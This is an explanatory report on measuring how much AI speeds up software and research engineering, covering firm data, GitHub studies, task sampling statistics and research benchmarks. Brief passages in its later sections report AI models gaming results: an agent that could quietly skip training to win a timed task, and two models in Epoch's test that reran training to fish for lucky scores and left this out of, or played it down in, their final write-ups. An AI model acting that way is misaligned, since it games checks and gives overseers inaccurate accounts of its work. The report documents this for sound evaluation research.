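The largest study of finished work inside companies suggests that review does become a bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events, including code changes, Jira tasks and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at adopting firms with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it or never did. This comparison isolates AI's effect only if all these firms would have followed similar trends without AI.

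Coding assistants increased lines of code by 12%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 9% and pull requests by 5%, though only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Agents increased the same measures by 30%, 20% and 23%, and all three effects were significant.

Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, whose code is in use, and completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both effects were small and not statistically significant, and for agents the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues didn't seem to be getting bigger, judging by a model that predicted how long each would take an engineer. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions.

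Firms could have used the saved time to employ fewer engineers instead of producing more. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in engineering employment, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

Even Anthropic has this kind of bottleneck. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, review and security now slowed her team down, while writing code rarely did.

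Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a larger gap among individual developers. They studied more than 100,000 people on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. They chose earlier developers because many current ones who seem not to use AI may use it privately. The table shows the change in weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Supervised agents" work alongside the developer, while "autonomous agents" complete a task alone.

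| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The study's headline 180% increase in commits is the sum of the effects of all three tools. The 30% increase in releases includes only autocomplete and supervised agents, so it is fairer to compare it with the roughly 140% increase in commits from those two tools, which is still much larger.

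Demirer and colleagues calculated the 180% increase in commits by averaging each developer's percentage change, so someone who went from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who went from 50 to 100. The figure therefore doesn't mean that total commits rose by 180%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The release figures exclude developers who had no releases in the weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample, so the commit and release figures partly describe different people.

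Developers may adopt a tool because they are about to start a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's estimated effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. They judged that GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, but they found a 23% effect for Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines. If some of that 23% reflects busy periods, the AI estimates may also be somewhat too high. Busy periods can't explain most of the increase in commits, but they could explain a larger part of the much smaller effect on releases.

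Demirer and colleagues then fitted a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The model fits the autocomplete results best when the two are hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). With their estimates, even unlimited output from one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most about 59% if human effort there stayed the same. They call the model highly stylized, and agents that take over later stages could raise this limit.

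### Could the short trials still be right?

A large saving on coding tasks can coexist with a small rise in output, so these results don't by themselves show that the short trials exaggerated AI's benefits. If AI cut the time for all coding by 55.8%, and coding took 17% of the working week, the same staff could do about 10% more work. Chen and Stratton's data don't rule out an increase of that size. The HTTP server result probably doesn't hold for all coding, but the evidence for that comes from trials of other tasks, not from the small rise in firms' output.

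Partial adoption could also hide a large effect on the engineers who use AI, because Chen and Stratton measured the effect of a firm starting to use it. If 40% of the engineers use a tool and each of them finishes 30% more work, the firm's output rises by only 12%.

A trial fixes the task and measures how long it takes, while studies of GitHub records count what developers produced when they could choose their work. A release can contain one small repair or a year of new features, so developers could do much more work without making many more releases. They might also use the time they save to improve quality or go home earlier. Firms and developers also didn't adopt AI at random, so part of the measured change may have other causes.

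A company could find out where the gains from AI are lost by running an experiment on its own work. It would draw tasks from its tracker, randomly allow or forbid AI for each, and separately record the hours spent on writing code, review and corrections, including the reviewers' hours. If AI cut writing time about as much as it did in the short trials but the amount of finished work hardly increased, the gains would be lost after the code was written. If AI cut writing time much less, the short trials' results wouldn't carry over even to the company's coding.

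## Choosing tasks and deciding how many are enough

A company running an AI experiment on its own work has to decide which tasks to draw from its tracker and how many. In most of the fixed-task trials above, researchers used one to three tasks and spent their budgets on participants. The Copilot trial, for example, had 95 people and one task.

More participants would have made Peng and colleagues' estimate of the time Copilot saves more precise, but only for the toy server. With a hundred times as many freelancers, the confidence interval of 21% to 89% less time would have narrowed to roughly 52% to 59%. Peng and colleagues still wouldn't have known how much time Copilot saves on a database query or a failing test, because nobody worked on either. They also couldn't have calculated how uncertain a guess about those tasks would be, since it takes at least two tasks to see how much AI's effect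 differs between tasks.

### Uncertainty from the choice of task

Suppose the target work consists of a great many tasks, each with its own true time ratio. It is convenient to average the logarithms of these ratios, so that halving the time and doubling it count as equal and opposite effects. Researchers draw J tasks at random, divide N participants evenly among them, and let half the people on each task use AI. The variance of their estimate of the average log ratio is then:

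variance = τ² / J + 4s² / N

Here τ² is the between-task variance, and s² is the variance in log time among people who do the same task under the same condition. The first term is the uncertainty from drawing these particular tasks, and only more tasks can reduce it. The second term is the error within tasks, which depends on the total number of participants and not on how they are divided among tasks.

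In an invented example, the typical time ratio is 0.8 and the between-task standard deviation of the log ratio, τ, is 0.4. About two thirds of tasks then have ratios between 0.54 and 1.19, and AI slows people down on nearly three tasks in ten. Even if researchers measured one randomly drawn task perfectly, the average over all tasks would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.2 either way (e^(1.96 × 0.4)). A ratio of 0.8 on that task would be compatible with an average from 0.37 to 1.75. With 25 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.4 / √25 = 0.08 and the factor to 1.17, so an estimate of 0.8 would put the average between 0.68 and 0.94.

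Real measurements also contain error within tasks. The next table adds it for 96 participants, with s set to 0.6:

| Tasks | People per task | Average uncertain by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.58 |
| 12 | 8 | 1.39 |
| 24 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 48 | 2 | 1.30 |

If all 96 people did the same task, the researchers would know the ratio for that task to within a factor of 1.27. If they spread the same people over 24 tasks, they would learn very little about any one task but much more about the average across tasks. Most of that improvement comes from the first dozen tasks, after which the main limit is the small number of people.

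How many tasks are enough depends on τ and on how precise the answer has to be. Leaving out the error within tasks, the numbers are:

| Between-task standard deviation | To know the average within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 1.2 | Within a factor of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 task | 5 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 19 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 74 | 271 |

These figures apply only when the researchers already know τ. If they have to estimate τ from only four tasks, the estimate is so imprecise that a correct interval is much wider.

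Nobody has measured τ well for AI and programming. As a rough guide, the six time ratios compared earlier have a standard deviation of 0.36 on the log scale. τ could be much smaller, because that spread also reflects chance and differences in people, tools and measurements. It could also be larger, because six studies can't cover all programming work. To measure τ properly, researchers would need several people to do each of many tasks with AI and several others to do them without it. They could then subtract the error within tasks from the variance they observe across tasks. METR's own-task trials don't allow this, because a developer did each task only once, either with AI allowed or without it.

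Adding up hours requires the plain average of the ratios, weighted by time, so an average of log ratios also has to be converted first. If the log ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 and long tasks benefit as much as short ones, the plain average is about 8% higher than the exponential of the average log ratio.

### Psychologists' version of the problem

In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues chose their subjects carefully but generalized freely to situations they had never sampled. In one of his own experiments, 25 judges rated the personalities of 46 people from photographs. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, distinguished two questions about such a result. One is whether new judges would give similar ratings to the same photographs, which he called "populational"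 generality. The other is whether the same judges would do equally well with photographs of new people, which he called "ecological" generality. Each has its own standard error, the first based on the number of judges and the second on the number of photographs. The Copilot trial's interval covers only the first kind of uncertainty.

Brunswik's remedy was *representative design*, in which researchers sample situations as carefully as they sample people. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how he tried it in an experiment published in 1944. For four weeks, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This gave 180 situations from one person, almost the reverse of the Copilot trial. The experiment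 supported conclusions about the situations in that student's life, but not about other people.

Psychologists who study language faced the same problem with words. Suppose researchers find that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. The difference may hold for nouns and verbs in general, or these particular nouns may just be easy. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized his fellow psychologists for treating such words as if they were the only ones of interest. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that language materials have to be a sample, because there are far too many possible sentences to test them all. The same is true of programming tasks.

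Ignoring this can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. In the invented programming example, suppose AI has no effect on average, but τ is 0.4 and 96 people all do one randomly drawn task. Researchers who wrongly treat the result as a test of AI's average effect on programming would find a "significant" effect 57% of the time instead of the intended 5%, although their finding would be correct for that one task.

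Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, note that researchers still seldom allow for the sampling of their materials, such as photographs of Black and white people, despite numerous warnings. In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni extends the criticism to tasks and research sites. A statistical model that treats tasks as a random sample will give a suitably wide interval, but it can't estimate how much results vary between tasks if the experiment has only one.

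According to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a statistics blog post, one remedy Clark suggested is to give each participant a different sample of items, ideally a random one. In a coding trial, this would mean spreading participants over many tasks, as in the lower rows of the first table.

### Drawing a sample from real work

Random sampling requires a population to sample from, which is hard to define in representative design. Dhami and colleagues report that Brunswik conceded his 1944 experiment had no precisely defined population of situations. He also called the method "a formidable task in practice". AI researchers can define a population more easily because companies and open-source projects already keep lists of much of their work.

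Suppose a software company wants to know how much AI speeds up its engineers. It could define the target work as all changes to its products that its 200 engineers started in the past year. That definition specifies whose work counts and over what period, but if the engineers already used AI that year, the target work will also include tasks they took on only because they had AI.

The task tracker is a natural starting point, but it omits work that engineers do without opening a ticket, such as answering questions, investigating false alarms and making small repairs. A list of finished changes would also leave out abandoned work, which might include the tasks where AI helped least. A short diary study could show how many hours the tracker misses.

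The company then describes each task by attributes that could change how much AI helps:

| Attribute | What to record | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Expected hours without AI | Writing instructions for the AI takes up more of a short task |
| Clarity | Whether the description settles what the result should do | AI may not shorten the time spent finding out what people want |
| Familiarity | The participant's experience with this code and this kind of task | Experts need less time without AI |
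| Checkability | How much of the result automatic tests can verify | An agent can find and correct its own errors |
| Dependence on others | How many people must answer questions or give approval | The wait may be just as long with AI |

Someone should record each task's characteristics, such as clarity and familiarity, before anyone tries the tasks with AI, because a person who has just watched an agent fail is more likely to decide that the task was unclear. Two people could also rate the same tasks independently to check that they understand "clarity" the same way. Unlike the other characteristics, familiarity depends on who does the task as well as on the task itself. If the company gives a maintainer's old task to a newcomer, the code and requirements stay the same but the familiarity changes.

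Even with two levels each, the five attributes give 32 combinations, more than a sample of 25 tasks can cover. The company could divide the list into groups, or strata, by the two attributes it expects to matter most, draw tasks at random within each group, and record the other three attributes.

Good strata can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose half the target work is easy to check, with an average log ratio of −0.6, and the other half is hard to check, with an average of 0. If the total between-task variance is 0.16, the difference between the halves accounts for 0.09 of it, leaving 0.07 within the strata. Drawing 12 tasks from each half then gives the same precision as drawing about 55 tasks without strata. If the chosen attribute doesn't predict AI's effect, stratifying neither helps nor hurts the company much.

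The company also has to account for task length when it samples. If 90 of its tasks take an hour each and ten take 30 hours, the long ones take up 77% of the total time but make up, on average, only a tenth of a simple random sample. The company can correct this by selecting tasks with probability proportional to their expected hours without AI. The plain average of the sampled tasks' time ratios then estimates the ratio for the whole list. This is expensive, because most of the sampled tasks will be long.

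Some tasks will be unusable because they involve customers' private data, need rare equipment or would take weeks. The company should publish how many tasks it excluded, why, and how many working hours they take up. If it excludes every task longer than a day and those tasks take up 40% of working hours, the result applies only to the other 60%.

### Correcting an imperfect sample

Most researchers will end up with a sample of tasks that doesn't match the target work. They can often correct this afterwards by giving more weight to the kinds of task they have too few of. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) sets out the conditions for this kind of adjustment, mainly for differences between groups of people. For tasks, the main condition is that researchers have measured everything that affects both which tasks enter the sample and how much AI helps with them.

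Weighting works only if the sample contains some tasks of each kind. If a fifth of the tested tasks have unclear requirements but half the real ones do, researchers can give the unclear tasks more weight. But if every tested task comes with a full specification, they can't use weighting to estimate what happens without one. Even two or three unclear tasks would be useful, though the estimate for them would be imprecise.

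Egami and Hartman also describe the less ambitious goal of establishing only the direction of an effect. Researchers would choose some tasks on which they expect AI to help very little and others on which they expect it to help a lot. If AI saves time on all of these tasks, it also saves time on average in the target work, provided the true average effect lies between the smallest and largest effects they tested.

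Such a test can succeed even if one task shows no significant saving. Suppose separate tests for a saving on five tasks give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. To test whether AI saves time on at least four of the five, researchers take the fourth-smallest value and double it, because two of the five tasks have p-values at least that large. The result, 0.04, is still significant. But they couldn't conclude that AI helps on all five tasks, and the test doesn't estimate how many hours it saves. Egami and Hartman report that only 11% of the experiments published in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019 contained any formal analysis of external validity in the main text, so neither method is common even in a field where researchers worry about the problem.

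### Synthetic tasks with realistic attributes

A representative sample doesn't have to consist of real tasks. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond proposed building materials that match the real ones in their measurable properties, such as how many clues they contain and how well each clue predicts the outcome. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which Hammond's team asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways, using ten features that experts considered essential. The engineers saw these features in films, bar graphs or formulas, so they didn't have to visit the roads.

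Researchers could write synthetic programming tasks with the same mix of attributes as a company's real tasks. If a third of the real tasks have incomplete requirements and a quarter need an answer from another team, the synthetic tasks could have the same proportions, and the researchers could pay someone to play the other team. This avoids exposing private code, and participants can't look up the finished change. But the synthetic tasks could still lack an attribute that the researchers didn't think to include.

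METR's 2025 paper on time horizons, which measured how long a task AI models could complete, offers a more detailed set of attributes. It scores tasks on 16 yes-or-no factors that together measure "messiness", meaning how far a task has the awkward features of real work. Seven of them show how different two assignments can be, although the answers here are only illustrative:

| Factor | The toy HTTP server | A change to a mature project |
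|---|---|---|
| The task comes from real work | No | Yes |
| Scoring is not purely automatic | No | Yes |
| The instructions leave some criteria unstated | No | Often |
| Participants get no ready means of checking their work | No | Sometimes |
| The surroundings change during the task | No | Sometimes, if others edit the same code |
| The task needs coordination in real time | No | Rarely |
| Mistakes can be irreversible | No | Rarely, before release |

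METR's tasks averaged about 3 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. They can't show directly how models do on the messiest work, and weighting can't make up for a missing kind of task. Within the range METR tested, models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length, but over time they improved at a similar rate on both.

A single score also doesn't show which factors matter. A task that changes while someone works on it and a task that a person has to grade may get the same score, yet AI could help a lot with one and very little with the other. METR also used the scores to study whether an agent succeeds alone. If messiness slows people without AI as much as people with it, a messy task could have the same time ratio as a clean one. A productivity trial should therefore record the factors separately and check which predict the time saved.

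### When participants choose the tasks

Asking people to bring their own work seems to avoid most of these problems, because the tasks are real and there can be hundreds of them. For a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the early-2025 trial. If those tasks were a random draw from the target work, a between-task standard deviation of 0.4 would leave the average uncertain by only about 3%.

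The tasks were not a random sample, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld work they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose that 60% of a developer's work has a time ratio of 0.9 and the other 40% has a ratio of 0.4, so the true overall ratio is 0.7. If the developer withholds half of the second kind, the trial will measure 0.775, and if they withhold all of it, 0.9. Collecting 8,000 tasks in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

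| Developers | Estimated change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the early-2025 trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero. Savings were probably larger on the withheld tasks and among the developers who refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The two groups also differed in their projects, so the gap between 18% and 4% doesn't show that experience in the first trial made people better at using AI. The gap could also be due to chance.

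Withholding a task before random assignment changes which work the result applies to, but abandoning one afterward can bias the comparison itself. In METR's trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the average time without AI is too low and AI looks less useful than it was. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, in which case the trial compared times for work of different quality.

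An outside reanalysis of these data estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer who seemed to gain most, it was 25%. The analyst tried several cutoffs before settling on an hour and gave no confidence intervals, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be partly or entirely due to chance.

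Even if that gap is real, it is small compared with the invented τ of 0.4. But it may understate how much AI's effect varies. Forecasts predict the effect imperfectly, so each group mixes tasks with large and small savings, and developers had kept back some of the tasks with the largest savings.

The same reanalysis estimated a saving of 20% after roughly correcting for the missing work. The correction assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the high end of those in the data. Half is probably too high, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. But the missing tasks may have had larger savings than the correction assumed. For the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks that AI could finish in two hours, the saving would have been 90%, far above the 25% at the top of the observed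 range. The corrected figure could therefore be too high or too low.

A second reanalysis estimated how much the early-2025 trial's result might change with other developers, projects and methods. A single trial can't show how much results vary between studies, so the analyst borrowed estimates from collections of medical and economic trials. With the economic figures, the time ratio in another trial could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 2.8, even with no change in the AI. The probability that the average effect was a slowdown was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. The wide range of time ratios mostly reflects the borrowed figures, and AI trials may vary more or less than trials in other fields. Still, a study is only one sample from all the studies that researchers could have run, just as the toy server is only one sample from all programming tasks.

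METR has listed several possible remedies. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to submit all their tasks. Assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks. However, it would probably drive away more of the people who dislike working without AI, and it would require more developers for the same precision. Researchers could also draw tasks from a project's tracker themselves. Developers could still refuse some, but the researchers would know which ones and could compare the attributes of the refused tasks with those of the rest.

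### Would a shared library of tasks help?

Writing 25 good tasks for one trial would take over 1,000 hours at FrontierCode's rate of more than 40 hours per task. If ten research teams split the work and shared the tasks, each would spend about 100 hours. This saving is the main argument for the standardized task libraries that experts proposed in interviews by Paskov and colleagues. The experts expected "huge economies of scale" and suggested that groups of organizations could contribute tasks jointly.

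To improve quality, the interviewees also suggested asking specialists and decision-makers how well each task represents the real work, before the trial, when nobody knows which answer would suit the results. Researchers could also publish in advance what they think a given result would imply outside the laboratory, and time the parts of a long task separately so that a participant who doesn't finish still provides information.

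A library could also help researchers estimate the between-task variance, which no single small trial can do well. If many teams used the same tasks and published their results for each task, they could pool the data. They could also compare a 2026 model with a 2027 model without worrying that the second trial had easier tasks, although the participants would still differ.

But trials that share tasks also share any error from the choice of tasks. With a between-task standard deviation of 0.4, a library of 25 tasks leaves the average uncertain by a factor of 1.17, and running forty trials on those same tasks would not reduce that uncertainty. The results might agree closely, and readers could mistake this for proof that the effect holds everywhere. If each team wrote its own tasks, the results would disagree more, but the errors from choosing tasks would tend to cancel out.

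Another problem is that once the library's tasks and solutions are online, AI models may learn them in training and participants may look them up. Keeping the tasks secret reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they are realistic. Tasks also become less representative of current work as tools and working habits change, but replacing them makes results harder to compare over time.

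Library tasks would also be unfamiliar to nearly everyone who attempts them. They could represent an engineer's first weeks in a new codebase quite well, but not the work of someone who has maintained one for ten years. Finding no gain on one approach to a problem also can't rule out gains on the others, as one of the interviewees warned about studies of AI misuse.

Paskov and colleagues didn't test the proposal, and only one of their 16 interviewees worked at an AI company. A reasonable version would be a task library much larger than any one trial needs, with attributes recorded for every task. Each team would draw its own random sample, weighted toward its target work, and add a few new tasks of its own. A common core of perhaps five tasks would allow comparisons between trials, while the rest would keep teams from all depending on the same small set. Studying maintainers' work would still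 require trials in which participants do their own tasks, with a record of what they withheld.

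## Task samples for research engineering

Research engineering is the practical side of AI research: writing training code, running experiments, finding out why they failed and making them run faster. Suppose a researcher suspects that removing duplicate web pages from the training data would improve a model. They first have to choose an experiment to test this, such as training two small models, one with the duplicates and one without. They change the program that prepares the data, start both runs and wait. One run crashes overnight. After they fix it and wait again, the model without duplicates scores slightly better, and they have to judge whether the difference would hold if they retrained both models from another random starting point.

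Even a task that lasts a full working day can hold only some of this:

| Part of the work | What fits into eight hours | What usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | Picking the next few tests of a given question | Deciding whether the question deserves a month |
| Changing training code | Adding a feature to a small program | Fitting it into a large codebase that many teams share |
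| Debugging runs | Finding a planted fault | Finding a fault that appears after three days on hundreds of chips |
| Optimizing speed | Making one script faster on one machine | Confirming that a full-size model still trains equally well |
| Reading results | Interpreting a finished set of charts | Realizing weeks later that a data error caused the result |
| Waiting for compute | Runs of a few minutes | Queues, and runs that take days |

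Waiting for compute delays a project just as waiting for review does. Suppose the project with the duplicate pages takes ten days, four of human work and six of waiting for runs. If AI halves the human work, the project takes eight days, which is only 1.25 times as fast. But AI could also shorten the wait by helping the researcher choose better experiments. If four days of runs were enough, the project would take six days.

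### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, was an early attempt to turn research engineering into a set of tasks. Each of its seven environments has a problem, some starting code and a function that scores the result. In one, participants try to make a fine-tuning script faster. In another, they restore as much performance as they can to a language model whose internal word representations have been scrambled. In a third, they use small training runs to predict which settings would work best in a much larger one. METR rescaled the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1, which allows averaging across problems with different units.

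METR compared 71 attempts by 61 machine-learning experts with attempts by agents running o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under equivalent conditions. With two hours per attempt, all the agents did better than the experts, but with eight hours, the experts did better than the best agents.

Those models and the ranking are long out of date, but the ranking's reversal between two hours and eight still matters for choosing tasks. Researchers who had tested only two-hour attempts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a day's work on the same problems.

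RE-Bench compares people with AI agents that work alone, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps a person. It also leaves out most of what the right-hand column of the table above lists. The problem and the measure of success are already chosen, the code is small enough to learn in a day, and nobody has to wait for a colleague or a busy cluster.

### METR's fixed-task pilot

In a pilot that METR published on November 30, 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave each eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. One of RE-Bench's environments uses the same kind of problem. Fable 5 users matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speedup factor of 1.8.

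METR published the pilot as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research. It ran the pilot to test a method that avoids the withheld tasks and refusals that occurred in its trials using participants' own tasks.

Counting active human time helps with another problem in those trials. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged their time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. If only the person's working time counts, it doesn't matter whether an agent runs for ten minutes or two hours in between. But active human time is a poor measure of calendar time or computing costs. A model that works alone for long stretches could save many human hours and still deliver the script a day later.

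The factor of 1.8 also depends on how quickly the Opus 4.6 group was still improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the script took 60 minutes at the start, and that Opus 4.6 users cut this to 32 minutes after 4.4 hours and to 30 after eight. If Fable 5 users reached 30 minutes after 4.4 hours, their speedup factor would be 1.8, but their script would be only two minutes faster than the other group's at that point. If Opus 4.6 users were instead still at 45 minutes after 4.4 hours and reached 30 after eight, the factor would be the same, but the advantage would be 15 minutes, which is far more useful. Reports of such trials should therefore include the whole curve of performance against time for each model.

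The pilot had no group without AI, but another trial could supply that comparison because time ratios multiply. If people with Opus 4.6 needed 70% of the time they would need without AI, people with Fable 5 would need 0.7 × 0.55, or about 39%. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down by 10%, the figure would be 61%. Both calculations require a trial that compares Opus 4.6 with no AI on the same task, to the same level of performance, and nobody has published one.

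The larger weakness is relying on a single task. Suppose the ratio between the two models varies across research tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, half the between-task figure in the earlier examples. A perfect measurement of 1.8 on one randomly drawn task would then be compatible with a typical speedup from 1.2 to 2.7. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the range would be 0.8 to 3.9, which includes no speedup.

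METR did not draw the task at random either, and speed optimization may suit newer models unusually well. A participant can time the script and try again, and AI companies can train models on such problems because a computer can check the answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If an older and a newer model both produce useless designs, switching to the newer one probably saves a researcher little time on that work. The 1.8 is therefore more likely to be above the average for research engineering than below it, though this is a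 guess based on how AI performs when working alone.

### Tasks with a number to improve

Most tests of AI research ability use problems like the fine-tuning script. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls these "number-go-up tasks", meaning tasks whose result is a number that anyone can check. They are convenient for delegating work to an AI as well as for measuring its ability, since a person can verify the result without trusting the AI. But people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number.

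Speedruns, in which competitors train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, are a popular example. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which AI models modified a small image classifier to reach 94% accuracy sooner on a single chip. The post calls the task very different from training a next-generation model, but a useful proxy because it is well defined and people have already put some effort into it. Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. In a timed trial, a participant's agent might speed up a fine-tuning script by quietly skipping part of the training, so graders should check the trained model as well as the time.

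The amount of compute in such tests varies widely. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 autonomous attempts at a speedrun for training a small language model, using 18 models. The longest attempts used eight H200 chips for eight days, or about 1,500 chip-hours. By Prime Intellect's account, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar problem with one H100 chip for less than a day, and Anthropic's internal test of automated research runs on ordinary processors. A model that wastes experiments may still do well when each one takes a minute, but do poorly when each one takes a day. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from its speedrun would carry over to real model training, however much compute the attempts use.

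METR (2026) used a wider set of tasks in September to evaluate whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It had ten business days and used five tasks, which included a low-budget speedrun and assessing a set of conceptual arguments. Five tasks can show that a model is weak at one kind of work, but they are too few to estimate an average over all research engineering, as the calculations in the previous section show.

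### Choosing experiments

Choosing experiments seems to be the part of research that is hardest to capture in a short task, but it can be measured if someone else sets the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models eight open-ended research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming, which kept coding skill out of the score. Attempts ended after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of wall-clock time. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

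The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores with less than half as much experimental compute. Sherburn reports this as a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide, but even at its low end the model needed less compute than the experts on these problems.

Sherburn's estimates of progress depend heavily on the unit. Measured by compute saved, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. Measured by final scores, the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout. As in the example of the fine-tuning script, the reason may be that when extra compute adds little to the score, a slightly better score is equivalent to a lot of extra compute. Suppose an expert gets 65 points after 20 hours and 70 after 40. A model that gets 70 after 20 hours is only five points ahead but has a multiplier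 of 2. A company short of chips might reasonably care more about the multiplier, while one that wants the best possible result might care more about the score.

### Whole research projects

AI models have done much worse when they also had to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with those of a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

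GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its repeats in its final write-up.

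The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished its analysis. Both had probably seen the paper in training, and both showed signs of remembering its details, but neither matched its result. Fable 5 also failed to match it when Epoch gave it the paper's full text. Part of the difficulty was therefore still in carrying out a known idea.

A second test gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the papers' original researchers scored the agents' work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had completed the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what would be publishable, for example, and were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working.

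These results seem to conflict with Sherburn's, but the comparisons differed greatly. Sherburn supplied the problem and tested a newer model, Opus 5.5, against experts given the same task. Epoch compared its agents with a single paper that was worth choosing because its idea had worked. Most human attempts to invent a training technique presumably fail too, so a fair baseline would be what human researchers achieve with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions. That would be expensive, and nobody seems to have tried it.

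### Working alone and helping people

None of these scores measures uplift, and they can mislead in either direction. A project might need 60 hours of engineering and 40 hours of judgment about what to try and what the results mean. An agent that can do only the engineering will fail the project if it works alone. But if a researcher can get the same engineering from it with ten hours of supervision, the project takes 50 hours instead of 100, a speedup factor of 2.

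METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models were far from automating research, and METR replied that the argument did not account for the possibility that models could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

Task samples can also overstate productivity gains. An agent may win a speedrun alone in an afternoon, cutting the human time for that task almost to zero, but a researcher who spends 2% of the year on that kind of optimization saves at most 2% of their working time.

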